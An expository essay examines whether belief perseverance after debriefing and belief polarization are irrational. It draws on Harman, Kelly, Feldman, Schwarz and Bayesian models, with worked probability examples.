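# Is belief perseverance irrational? Philosophical and rational-choice accounts

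## The debriefing experiments and Harman's case for keeping beliefs

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief, in whole or in part, after learning that the evidence that produced it was false. For example, someone hears that a colleague lost a previous job for stealing, then learns that the story was about someone else with the same surname, but still hesitates to leave a wallet on the desk. Psychologists have studied the effect in the laboratory since the 1970s and have usually considered it a reasoning error. Several philosophers and rational-choice theorists have argued that some of this persistence, or something close to it, is reasonable.

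The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that people may keep beliefs after losing track of their original reasons for them, since nobody could keep track of all their reasons. The philosopher Thomas Kelly examined people who scrutinise unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. This habit can lead to belief polarization, where people with opposed views each grow more confident after seeing the same mixed evidence. Bayesian theorists, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities, have asked when a consistent reasoner would also persist in a belief or polarize. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that some beliefs are stubborn because they mark membership of a group, and people who give them up could lose friends and standing.

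"Reasonable" has two senses in this debate. Epistemic rationality is believing what one's evidence supports. Practical rationality is doing, or being disposed to do, what best serves one's goals. A patient who overestimates the chance of recovery may stick to a hard treatment more faithfully, and so have a practical reason for a belief that the medical evidence does not support. An example in McGrath's *Memory and epistemic conservatism* (2007) uses the epistemic sense. When a friend emails to cancel lunch, it becomes rational to stop believing that the lunch will happen, because the email is good evidence that it won't. It would be odd to explain this by the expected benefits of dropping the belief, or by a moral duty to drop it.

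Most laboratory evidence on belief perseverance comes from debriefing experiments, in which researchers give people false feedback, tell them it was false, and then measure what they still believe.

### The suicide-note study

The best-known debriefing experiments are the two that Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) report in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The subjects tried to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones, a task that the experimenters presented as a measure of social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters then told each subject that she had succeeded or failed, a result they had fixed in advance and at random. In the debriefing they explained this, and the subjects understood and accepted it. Yet when the subjects predicted their future success at the task and rated their own ability,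 their answers still leaned towards the false score.

Random assignment makes this finding hard to explain away. A subject might have had good private grounds for thinking herself perceptive, but such grounds would be about equally common among subjects assigned to success feedback and those assigned to failure feedback. A gap between the groups that survives the debriefing must therefore come from the feedback somehow.

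In the second experiment, observers watched the subject receive her score and overheard the debriefing. Ross and colleagues found substantial perseverance in the observers too, so wounded or flattered pride cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment also compared two kinds of debriefing. The "outcome" version, which disclosed only that the score was fake, did not remove the impressions. The "process" version also explained how an impression can outlast the evidence for it, and it generally removed the perseverance.

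Later research on debriefing suggests the same, though there is fairly little of it. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, review early studies in which standard debriefings mostly failed to fully undo the effects of what subjects had heard, and later ones in which fuller explanations did better. Their own experiments test memory, so they are analogous to the suicide-note study but do not replicate it. Participants watched a video of a theft and then answered leading questions which implied, for instance, that a woman's gray jacket was red. About a week after an ordinary debriefing, some still endorsed the false details. In the second experiment, with 439 participants, a debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated the effect.

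### Why perseverance looks like an error

Bayes' rule gives a precise version of the complaint. In its odds form the rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio},$$

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Take an invented subject who starts out 50% confident that she is good at spotting fake suicide notes, which is odds of 1 to 1. She receives a high score. Suppose that 80% of good judges would score this high and only 20% of poor ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, her odds become 4 to 1, and her confidence should rise to 80%.

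Then she learns that the experimenter assigned the scores by lot. A poor judge was as likely to receive this score as a good one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. That leaves her original odds unchanged, and she should go back to 50%. If she reports 65%, she has kept half of the shift even though nothing now supports it.

The benchmark assumes that she fully believes the debriefing, an assumption that some Bayesian accounts drop. It also assumes that she has gained no other relevant evidence in the meantime. If both assumptions hold, the 65% seems impossible to defend on epistemic grounds.

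### Harman's argument

Harman's defence, in *Change in View* (1986), is part of an account of how people with limited memories should revise the beliefs they already have. Harman doubted that they could do this by Bayesian updating. As Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book, the method needs prior probabilities for an enormous number of combinations of propositions, too many for anyone to remember. Harman treats belief as mostly all-or-nothing and asks when a person should give up a belief.

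Harman contrasted two theories of when a person should give up a belief. On the foundations theory, she should drop it once she no longer has an adequate justification for it, while on the coherence theory she may keep it unless she has a positive reason to drop it. The labels, which have other uses in philosophy, here mark a disagreement about whether people must keep track of their reasons for what they believe.

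The argument for coherence begins with the observation that people rarely remember their original reasons for believing things. Most adults know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but have no idea who told them. Harman argued that they shouldn't try to remember, because memory and retrieval are limited and the mind needs the room for things that matter. Storing their reasons would mean storing "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises" (Harman, quoted in Millgram 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*), along with all the intermediate steps. Harman called the general principle clutter avoidance. Under the foundations theory, people who sensibly follow this principle should give up most of their beliefs, because they no longer have the justifications they started with. Harman found that absurd and concluded that the foundations theory is false. On his alternative, people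 may keep a belief "in the absence of a special reason not to" (Harman, quoted in Doyle 1992, *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*).

This is a form of epistemic conservatism, the view that already holding a belief gives some justification for keeping it. Harman gave it a limit, which he called positive undermining, that matters a great deal for debriefing. A person must give up a belief if she comes to believe that her reasons for it are no good, but not merely because she cannot say what those reasons were.

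Harman gives the example of Karen, a student who receives an aptitude report indicating that she has a talent for science and music but little talent for history or philosophy. Her grades only partly match the report, since she has done well in history and badly in music. She trusts the report and concludes that her history course must have been easy and that she must not have worked hard enough at music. Some days later she learns that the scores were someone else's and that her own are lost.

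On the foundations theory, Karen must drop every belief that rested on the report, including her beliefs that she has a talent for music and that her history course was easy. Coherence favors keeping most of them, because for Harman it consists largely of explanatory connections, and most of Karen's new beliefs still explain one another or her grades. Harman also wanted revisions to be small, as measured by the number of beliefs a person adds and drops. If Karen gives up only the belief that the report was accurate, she makes a very small change and her remaining views about herself are still coherent. Positive undermining can override these considerations. If Karen sees that the report was her only reason for thinking herself musical, she now believes that her reason was no good, and she must drop the belief. If she no longer sees the connection, she has no such belief about her reasons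 and may go on thinking herself musical.

On Doyle's account of Harman's book, Harman took the debriefing experiments to show that people do not keep track of which of their beliefs justify which, so they cannot tell when new information undermines the basis of a belief. This is a weaker defence of the subjects than it may seem, because a debriefed subject avoids clinging to a belief she knows to be baseless only by failing to notice that it is baseless.

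### Is it really too costly to keep track of reasons?

People who think about how to program belief revision have criticized the clutter premise. Millgram points out that it is easy to make a computer record what supports each of its conclusions. When the computer deletes a conclusion, it follows the recorded links to whatever that conclusion supported and deletes those too, unless they have independent support. Harman's alternative may be much harder to carry out, because a reasoner has to compare the coherence of whole systems of belief. If coherence depends on how reliably beliefs support one another along every available path, then measuring it is a version of the network reliability problem, which computer scientists regard as intractable in general. Millgram says this is only probable, because Harman never defined coherence exactly.

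Doyle, who built one of the first programs of this pointer-following kind, makes a related reply to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Gärdenfors had claimed that the burden of tracking the sources of beliefs far outweighs the benefit. Doyle objects that Gärdenfors did not analyze that burden. For the simplest kind of recorded reason, the time needed to update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Gärdenfors's own method ranks beliefs by how reluctant one should be to give them up, and it can take exponential time even when the ranking never changes.

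These replies undermine the idea that coherence is generally the less demanding method. They do less damage to Harman's premise about people, who do forget where they learned things, even if a computer could store that information. A different problem with the premise is that the poor working of a cluttered mind gives a practical reason for a policy of forgetting, but no evidence that any particular belief is true. Feldman complains that Harman tells people how they ought to reason without making clear what goal the "ought" serves. He adds that an employer who rewarded trivial beliefs would give an employee some sort of reason to fill her head with them. Clutter avoidance may show that it is practically rational to be a person who forgets her reasons, but it does not settle whether her remaining beliefs are epistemically rational.

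### Feldman's middle position

Harman's argument also assumes that people who have forgotten their original reasons have no justification left, which Feldman denies. He could not recall how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about who holds prominent offices were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him when he mentioned the governor. This gave him a current justification that took up almost no room in memory. So a theory can require a current justification for every belief without making most beliefs unjustified. The requirement still rules out some beliefs. If Feldman believed that it would be sunny for next Sunday's picnic, with no forecast and no record of being right about such things, he would count the belief as unjustified. The coherence theory would let him keep it until he came to think his reasons were bad.

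Feldman's position fairly clearly implies that a debriefed subject in the suicide-note study is not justified in keeping her belief about her ability. She may have a general ground for trusting her opinions about her own abilities. But the Cuomo belief rested partly on the fact that nobody had corrected it, and the experimenter has just corrected hers.

Conservatives can accept some of this without giving up their view. McGrath describes a man who picked up from his six-year-old son the false belief that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. He had good reason to doubt the source at the time, but he has since forgotten it and now holds the belief along with what he knows about Rome and Carthage. McGrath argues that it is rational for him to keep the belief, since from his present point of view abandoning it makes no more sense than abandoning the rest. McGrath bases this argument on the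 epistemology of memory and explicitly does not rely on Harman's appeal to clutter, so he is defending the epistemic rationality of keeping the belief. He adds in a note that if a person has forgotten her original evidence for a belief, even very strong evidence against that original evidence need not make it rational to give up the belief.

This is about as close as the conservative position comes to defending perseverance. Suppose a woman has thought of herself for twenty years as a good judge of character and has no memory of why. She reads in a newspaper that a laboratory used to hand out fake scores. She was once a subject there, but she does not remember it and does not connect the article with herself. It would be harsh to call her irrational for keeping that belief. The subjects of Ross and colleagues, by contrast, learned the truth about a score they had received earlier in the same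 session, and they knew which score the experimenter meant.

### Is debriefing itself positive undermining?

That difference is the basis of the most direct objection to using Harman's theory to defend perseverance. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, reads Harman's case against the foundations theory as implying that perseverance is rational, and argues that this does not follow on Harman's own terms. Debriefing is a case of positive undermining. An experimenter who tells a subject that her score was random is telling her that her reason for thinking herself perceptive is no good. If she accepts this and still thinks herself perceptive, she breaks the coherence theory's one rule for such cases, so her belief is irrational even without appeal to the foundations theory.

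A defender of Harman can reply that positive undermining requires the subject to believe both that the score was fake and that her opinion of herself is based on it. On Harman's diagnosis, the debriefed subject lacks the second belief. By the time of the debriefing, she may have remembered occasions when she read a friend's mood correctly, and she may think her confidence is based on those.

Subjects given the process debriefing, which explained how impressions outlast their evidence, generally gave the impression up. This is roughly what one would expect if Harman was right that they had missed the connection and the explanation made them see it, though they may also have learned which answers the experimenter would think sensible. The result does not support the claim that their earlier persistence was reasonable. If they had held good independent reasons for the impression, a short lecture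 on perseverance should not have changed their minds. So Godden's conclusion holds for any subject who sees what her belief rested on. Harman's theory does not require a subject who fails to see this to revise her belief, but she has still overlooked something obvious, and the benchmark for her is still 50%.

### Lost evidence and refuted evidence

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) defends keeping beliefs without relying on clutter, arguing that a rational person sometimes ought to hold on to a belief that her present evidence no longer supports. In the familiar example, someone learns from a renowned biologist that frogs have three livers, and years later she still believes it but has forgotten the conversation. Schwarz thinks this example proves little, because the surviving belief may itself be evidence that she once had good evidence, which is close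 to Feldman's point about Cuomo. Schwarz therefore considers stranger cases, such as a person who builds an exact duplicate of her own brain in a vat and switches it on. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories, so on some common assumptions her evidence no longer favours her being the original. Schwarz holds that she should still be confident that she is the original.

His principle is roughly that one should not revise a belief after learning something one had already rationally judged irrelevant to it. The builder knew all along that the duplicate would exist and never thought that this cast doubt on who she was. If she were to become unsure anyway, she could foresee that her beliefs would become less accurate. She would also predictably lose money. On Monday she would pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if she once went to school. By Saturday, unsure whether she has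 a past at all, she would sell it back for $0.60.

Schwarz's principle does not cover refuted evidence, and when applied to debriefing, it favours revision. Before the debriefing, the subject with 80% confidence should say that she is 50% likely to be a good judge if her score turns out to be random. So the news is relevant by her own standards, and the principle does not license her to ignore it.

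The supporting arguments also count against her. One measures inaccuracy as the squared distance between a person's confidence in a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the right probability is 50%, a confidence of 80% has an expected inaccuracy of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a confidence of 50%. She could also lose money by trading at prices she considers fair. Before the debriefing, she sells for $0.50 a ticket that pays $1 if she is a good judge. The sale is void unless she learns that the score was random. When she learns this, she stays at 80% and buys the ticket back for $0.80, losing $0.30 whether or not she is a good judge.

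### Was there ever a justified belief to keep?

Harman, McGrath and Schwarz all defend keeping a belief the person already held, which in Schwarz's cases she held with good reason. In *The Transparency of Denial* (1985), Daniel Wegner, Gary Coulton and Richard Wenzlaff raise doubts about describing perseverance as keeping an earlier belief. They told some subjects before the task that the feedback would be false, but it still influenced how those subjects evaluated themselves afterwards.

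These subjects knew the likelihood ratio was 1 when they received the score, so on the benchmark their confidence should have stayed at 50% throughout, and 80% was never the right answer. Conservatism doesn't justify their belief, because it permits keeping a belief one already has, and they should never have formed this one. Harman's account of lost reasons doesn't fit either, because they received the warning before the score.

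It does not follow that the ordinary debriefing effect has the same cause. People who hear the truth only afterwards did believe the score for a while, with good reason, and some of what remains may be a full belief. But a score can evidently affect people's self-ratings even if they never had grounds to believe it, perhaps because hearing "you did very well" makes them imagine doing well, and denying the statement does not undo that. Greenspan and Loftus describe something similar in a memory study, in which a suggestive interview led some people to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After the debriefing, more than half of them retracted the memory. Another 38% stopped believing in the ride but kept some of the memory, and one of them reported still having images of the balloon. Only one participant still both believed in the ride and remembered it.

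If some subjects in the suicide-note study were in that state, their ratings recorded an association they would have rejected on reflection, and it is misleading to ask whether they were entitled to their belief. A rating scale cannot distinguish them from subjects who still believed they were perceptive, and Harman's argument could excuse only the second group.

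## Kelly on scrutinising unwelcome evidence more closely

Thomas Kelly's defence concerns cases where people examine evidence more closely when it conflicts with what they already believe. Nobody withdraws the evidence in these cases, whereas the researchers in the debriefing experiments withdrew the evidence they had given. The defence still bears on debriefing, because a subject who has examined her own memories this way may have found new reasons for her belief by the time she learns that her score was false.

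### The capital punishment study

Kelly starts from an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper describe in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card giving only the result, and later the method, some criticisms and the data. The students rated each study and reported how far their views had moved, on scales from -8 to 8.

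Proponents rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, giving the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the anti-deterrence study -1.6. Opponents gave them -2.1 and -0.3. After reading everything, proponents reported moving 1.5 points further towards capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The results cards alone had moved the two groups apart by less, 0.6 points for proponents and 0.5 for opponents. After each card, both groups reported shifting towards the result they had just seen, but each shifted further when it liked the result.

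Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, calls polarization well confirmed, but later work supports only part of that. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found nearly the same gaps in how the two sides rated the studies. Their subjects also reported moving apart. But people may misjudge how much their opinions have changed, and Guess and Coppock say that no replication has found polarization by comparing people's answers before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call polarization real but infrequent. They distinguish people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who had no position and form a moderate one.

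The original study also lacked a comparison group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock therefore ran a larger experiment, which randomly assigned 686 people to read different mixtures of the same materials. Both camps tended to move with the evidence. According to the corrected figures in the article's *Errata*, replacing two anti-deterrence studies with two pro-deterrence ones would raise support for capital punishment by about 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among proponents and 0.23 among opponents. Most of the separate effects behind these totals were too small to distinguish from zero, but none suggested a backlash. Polarization may need harsher conditions, since *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions and found polarization only when the arguments were contentious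 and vitriolic.

People reliably judge unwelcome studies more harshly than welcome ones, but their views don't usually end up further apart. Kelly's question is still worth asking about the people whose views do.

### The dogmatism paradox

Perhaps people who polarize dismiss whatever contradicts them. An argument that Kelly takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke seems to justify this. Suppose Ann is justified in believing that the death penalty deters murder. She can then infer that any evidence against deterrence is misleading, because it supports a false conclusion. Someone who wants true beliefs should ignore misleading evidence, so Ann can apparently ignore all evidence against deterrence without looking at it.

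Harman, who first published the puzzle, also gave what Kelly regards as the essentials of the solution. Before Ann meets any contrary evidence, she is justified in thinking that it would be misleading. Once she has met it, she may no longer be justified in believing in deterrence, and then she has no grounds for dismissing the evidence as misleading. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and dogmatism*, considers a harder version, in which she resolves in advance to avoid such evidence, while her belief is still justified. According to Salow, the best existing replies hold that decisions should depend on probabilities and not on what one knows, so even a 5% chance of being wrong can make a study worth reading.

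Kelly also argues from the order of evidence. Suppose that two equally reliable experts disagree about something on which Ann has no opinion. If she is a dogmatist, she will believe whichever expert she consults first, even if she chose that one because the office was nearer. This violates Kelly's principle that the order in which a person acquires her evidence makes no difference to what it is reasonable for her to believe.

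But Kelly does not think the subjects in these experiments were dogmatists. A dogmatist only has to know which side a study favours, whereas real subjects pay more attention to the unwelcome study than the welcome one. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and as a result judged them weaker.

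### Finding flaws and finding rival explanations

Kelly explains why this might be legitimate with two versions of a story about Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues. Cebes is confident that people do not have immortal souls, and Socrates offers an argument that they do. In the first version, Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, and he looks no further, which is dogmatic. In the second, he also suspects a mistake, but the suspicion makes him study the argument closely until he finds that a word changes its meaning halfway through. He would have missed this if he had begun as an agnostic. His earlier opinion explains why he found the equivocation, but his reason for rejecting the argument is the equivocation itself, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortality gave it.

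Flaws in a statistical study work the same way, and Kelly cites a psychologist who judged people's criticisms in the capital punishment study largely appropriate. But some people who scrutinise evidence may not be like the second Cebes. In Edwards and Smith's model, people who meet an unwelcome argument search their memories for material to use against it, including evidence against its conclusion. If Ann marks a study down because she remembers other evidence for deterrence, she counts that evidence twice, since it had already made her confident. The search may also be a formality. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny*, a conference abstract replying to Kelly, counts scrutiny as good only if the evidence had a real chance of lowering the person's confidence.

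Kelly's other mechanism is a search for rival explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. Someone who believes in deterrence already has an explanation and tends to stop there. A doubter is more likely to look for another one, and might notice that the neighbour has more young men. Kelly holds that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which plausible alternatives a person is aware of. He gives the historical example of animals being suited to their surroundings. Before the nineteenth century, this fact gave a good deal of support to the hypothesis that God designed them. Once Darwin had offered natural selection as another explanation, the same fact supported design less, even for someone who had no reason to prefer Darwin's explanation.

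An invented example shows how far this can separate two people. Ann starts out 60% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and Ben starts at 40%. Both read one study on each side. Taken at face value, the favourable study has a result that is 80% likely if the death penalty deters and 20% likely if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who notices a rival explanation sees that the result was, say, 60% likely even without deterrence, and for that reader the ratio falls to 4/3. The unfavourable study is the mirror image, with a ratio of 1/4 at face value and 3/4 once the reader has noticed a rival. Ann and Ben each find a rival only for the study they dislike. Multiplying the starting odds by the two ratios gives

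$$\text{Ann: } \tfrac{3}{2}\times 4\times \tfrac{3}{4}=\tfrac{9}{2}, \qquad \text{Ben: } \tfrac{2}{3}\times \tfrac{4}{3}\times \tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{2}{9},$$

so Ann ends near 82% and Ben near 18%. If both had noticed both rivals, or neither had noticed any, the studies would have cancelled out and left them at 60% and 40%.

Neither mechanism justifies everything the Stanford students reported. After reading the details and criticisms, proponents said the anti-deterrence study had moved them 0.7 points towards capital punishment. A study with a fatal flaw has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change a reader's view. Finding the flaw doesn't normally make the study evidence for the opposite conclusion.

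### Does the order of evidence matter after all?

Kelly used the order principle against the dogmatist, and it seems to count against his own subjects too. Suppose Clara starts at 50% confidence and reads the favourable study first. She goes to 80%, becomes a believer, finds the rival explanation for the unfavourable study and ends at 75%. If she reads the studies in the opposite order, she ends at 25%.

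Kelly replies that Clara does not have the same evidence in the two cases, except in the narrow sense that the data are the same. In a broad sense, her evidence includes everything she is aware of that affects what she is justified in believing, including the explanations she has thought of. The order in which she read the studies caused her to think of one explanation and not the other. But anyone who had the same data and had thought of the same explanations should be at 75%, however they got there. Kelly admits that Clara could easily have had different evidence, but he is not convinced that this makes her belief unreasonable.

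Westfall (2024), in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, finds this use of "evidence" strained because it implies that people change a body of evidence whenever they think about it. Westfall prefers to say that the order principle holds for ideal reasoners, who never overlook anything, and that people with limited time will sometimes break it. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, since Clara may reasonably be at 75% on both views.

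### How much to scrutinise, and what to believe afterwards

Kelly separates how much effort a person should put into examining a study from what she should believe afterwards. The amount of effort is a practical matter. Having to leave for the airport is a good reason for Ann to stop looking for flaws, but it has no bearing on how likely it is that the death penalty deters murder. So even if Ann should have divided her time more evenly, it does not follow that 82% is the wrong level of confidence given what she found.

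Kelly doubts that it is a mistake to scrutinise unwelcome evidence more closely. Scientists spend far more time on results that conflict with accepted theory than on results it already explains, and few people think them unreasonable for it. Westfall gives the example of a friend you know to be kind. It would be neurotic to spend hours looking for hidden motives behind a kind act, but an apparently cruel one deserves a second look because it is more likely to be misleading. This defence depends on having good grounds for the original opinion. Someone who took a view on deterrence from a party leaflet has much less reason to expect the opposing studies to be the faulty ones.

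### Correcting for a known bias

Kelly's defence has a large qualification. A person who knows that people scrutinise evidence unevenly also knows which way her own evidence probably leans, and Kelly says that she should lower her confidence to allow for it. He compares her to someone whose only source of information about a man called Leopold passes on everything bad about him and holds back everything good. Such a person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until she learns about the filtering, but then she should revise her opinion. Kelly argues that his own readers, too, should be less confident of any belief that has probably benefited from the bias, unless they have special reason to think themselves exceptions.

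The correction can be large. If Ann learns about selective scrutiny and becomes certain that she would have found a rival explanation for the favourable study had she looked as hard, she should treat its likelihood ratio as 4/3, which returns her to 60%. If she instead thinks it 50% likely that there is such a rival, the result was 40% likely without deterrence, so the ratio is 2 and she should be at about 69%.

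Westfall disagrees with Kelly here. People who accept the evidence on vaccines or climate change also look for flaws in opposing arguments but not in their own side's, and Westfall thinks it would be absurd for them to become less confident on learning this. In Westfall's view, any reason to become less confident must come from general puzzles about disagreement and the origins of beliefs, not from anything specific to polarization. But Kelly's correction can allow for these cases. Its size depends on how likely the welcome evidence is to have undiscovered flaws, and thousands of researchers have already looked for flaws in the evidence on vaccines. Ann has no such assurance about a single study she read once.

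### McWilliams's objection

Kelly holds that the beliefs of people who have never heard of the bias can be reasonable, because facts of which a person is completely unaware are not part of her evidence. McWilliams (2021), in *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, accepts Kelly's description of the mechanisms but denies that the resulting beliefs are justified. As Westfall reports the argument, a person's evidence includes what McWilliams calls motivated defeaters, which are problems she could grasp just by reflecting further on the evidence she has, but misses because she isn't motivated to reflect. The rival explanation of the favourable study is such a problem for Ann. If it is part of her evidence, her evidence doesn't support 82%.

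Westfall objects that this is too strict. A person with enough motivation might find almost any flaw, so nobody could be justified in believing something on evidence with a flaw they had missed, however subtle. Westfall prefers to require a minimum level of scrutiny, but admits to not knowing where to set it.

The effort a person has already made on the other side may set a natural limit, though. Ann found a rival explanation for the unfavourable study. If a rival explanation for the favourable one was no harder to find, counting it against her that she missed it doesn't demand unusual cleverness or endless patience. This narrower version of McWilliams's objection seems fair, and it applies to exactly the cases in which polarization comes from uneven effort.

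Kelly is uneasy about these cases. He suggests that people's intuitions about someone like Ann are less firm because she filtered the evidence herself, whereas the person with the low opinion of Leopold had no part in the filtering. McWilliams similarly contrasts a person who scrutinises selectively with someone who merely hears the conclusion from her. The listener may be justified even if the speaker is not. Kelly can still say that Ann's confidence fits everything she has noticed, but that is a limited defence if she noticed so little because of how she chose to examine the evidence.

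### The debriefed person who has found other reasons

Kelly ends by considering people who hold a belief for years while their reasons for it change. Such a person may admit that her first reasons were poor but say this no longer matters because she now has better ones. Kelly thinks this is too hasty, since the person may have the better reasons only because her existing belief affected what she noticed and what she explained away.

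A subject in the suicide-note study could go through the same process in an hour. She receives a high score, remembers several occasions when she guessed that a friend was upset, and blames tiredness for the times she guessed wrong. Then she learns that the score was false. Her memories are real and the debriefing does not refute them, so if she does not know about the bias, Kelly's account allows her to stay somewhat above 50%. It does not allow this for a subject who has found no other reasons.

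Once she understands how she came by those memories, she has to correct for it. Since the scores were random, the women who received low ones had, on average, just as many good and bad guesses to remember. If she had been one of them, she would probably have remembered the bad ones. If she would have found a few successes after a high score whether or not she was a good judge, they are almost no evidence that she is one, and she should return to about 50%. The fuller "process" debriefing gave subjects much of the information they needed to see this.

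## Bayesian models of persistence and polarization

The figure of 50% for the debriefed subject assumes that she fully believes the debriefing. She has some excuse for doubting it, since it comes from someone who has just admitted to deceiving her. Suppose she still thinks it 10% likely that her high score was real. If it was real, she should be 80% confident that she is a good judge, and if it wasn't, 50%. Her overall confidence should then be

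$$0.9\times 50\% + 0.1\times 80\% = 53\%,$$

so a consistent Bayesian can stay above her starting point after a debriefing.

### How much doubt would it take?

The remaining difference of three percentage points is small. To justify staying at 65%, she would have to believe there was a 50% chance that the score was real, which is hard to reconcile with Ross and colleagues' report that their subjects accepted the debriefing. Those subjects rated themselves on scales and did not state probabilities, so an exact comparison is impossible.

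Doubt may matter more outside the laboratory, where a correction often comes from a different source than the original claim. Psychologists call people's reliance on retracted information the continued influence effect. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, model it as a conflict between two witnesses who may differ in reliability. On average, their 101 participants accepted the assumptions that would make some persistence rational. But very few did the full calculation the model requires, which means that many who held those assumptions must have reached their answers some other way.

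*Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) states that persistence is rational if and only if the source of the retraction is less credible than the source of the original claim. In a debriefing experiment, the same person usually supplies both the claim and the retraction, so a subject who distrusts the retraction has much the same reason to distrust the claim.

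Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, fitted a model of this kind to each of 200 Americans. The participants read that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, and later that a second prosecutor had denied it. They also estimated how likely a reliable or unreliable prosecutor would be to make the accusation if the politician was guilty or innocent. The researchers used these answers to calculate what each person ought to believe. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points out of 100 after the accusation and returned to roughly its starting level after the denial, so there was no perseverance for distrust to explain. People's beliefs changed broadly as the model predicted, though by less.

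An experiment with coloured balls gives the best evidence that doubt does not fully explain belief perseverance. In *Retractions* (2025), Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis showed people draws from a box containing one "truth ball", either blue or yellow, and some "noise balls", half of them blue and half yellow. People saw the colour of each ball but not its type, and estimated the chance that the truth ball was blue. Sometimes they then saw a retraction, which told them that an earlier draw had been a noise ball. The rules determined how far a retraction should move beliefs, so the researchers could compare it with a new draw that should have moved them equally far. On average, people's estimates moved about 50% less after the retraction than after the equivalent draw.

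Nobody in this experiment had a motive to lie or a self-image to protect. Gonçalves and colleagues think that retractions are harder to process because "that ball was noise" is informative only in combination with the ball's colour. People took longer over retractions and gave less accurate and more variable answers. They did better when the retraction concerned the latest draw, since they could go back to their previous estimate. A debriefed subject who has spent an hour thinking about her score can't easily do that. Her difficulty may explain why she stays at 65%, but staying there is still a mistake by a Bayesian standard.

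### When the same evidence pushes two people apart

Bayesians have had more success in defending polarization. If two people agree on the likelihood ratio of some evidence, they must move in the same direction. With a ratio of 4, someone at 60% goes to 86% and someone at 40% goes to 73%. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that convergence is therefore as irrational as divergence in this simple situation, although people usually consider it sensible for two opponents who see the same mixed evidence to both move towards the middle.

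Things change if a third factor also affects the evidence. The same authors' earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), describes two managers, Alice and Bob, who are considering Carol for promotion. Carol scores 50 on an aptitude test. Alice knows that the test is marked out of 60 and is impressed, while Bob takes the score for a percentage and is not. For the calculation, Jern and colleagues replace the test with a line on Carol's résumé saying that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. Alice thinks the *Directory* is reputable and Bob thinks it isn't. They agree on how likely the line would be in each case:

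| | Carol is qualified | Carol is unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| The *Directory* is reputable | 90% | 10% |
| The *Directory* is disreputable | 10% | 50% |

The bottom row reflects the assumption that people who would pad a résumé with a worthless listing are mostly unqualified. Alice starts out 60% confident that Carol is qualified, and Bob 40%. Suppose that Alice is 90% sure the *Directory* is reputable and Bob only 10%. Alice then gives the line a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% if Carol is qualified and 14% if she isn't. The ratio of about 5.9 raises her confidence that Carol is qualified to 90%. Bob's probabilities for the line are 18% and 46%, and the ratio of about 0.39 lowers his confidence to 21%.

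In the network for this example, arrows run to the résumé from both Carol's ability and the *Directory*'s reputation. Two people who agree on the whole network can change their beliefs in opposite directions only if they disagree about something that affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis. When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to such networks, simulated pairs diverged in 5% to 12% of trials, so the result doesn't depend on carefully chosen probabilities.

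The third factor can itself be a political issue. Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that two people can polarize on several issues at once. Suppose a liberal and a conservative disagree about economic and immigration policy. The liberal assigns probability 3/8 to the liberal policy being best on both issues, 1/8 to the conservative policy being best on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixed combinations, so she is 62.5% confident in the liberal policy on each issue. The conservative's beliefs are the mirror image of hers. Both then learn that the mixed combinations are wrong, but not which side is right. The liberal's confidence in the liberal policy on each issue rises to 75%, while the conservative's falls from 37.5% to 25%. With two issues and two options on each, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can leave two Bayesians further apart on both issues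 no matter how much of it they see.

### Could be rational, or is?

Jern and colleagues also built a model that reproduces most of the pattern in the capital punishment study. It assumes that studies tend to be accurate when expert opinion is correct, but are no better than chance when it is wrong, because researchers are biased towards what they already believe. In this model, a supporter who is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks it only 20% likely that the experts agree, should become about 88% confident after reading one study on each side. An opponent with the opposite views should fall from 20% to about 12%.

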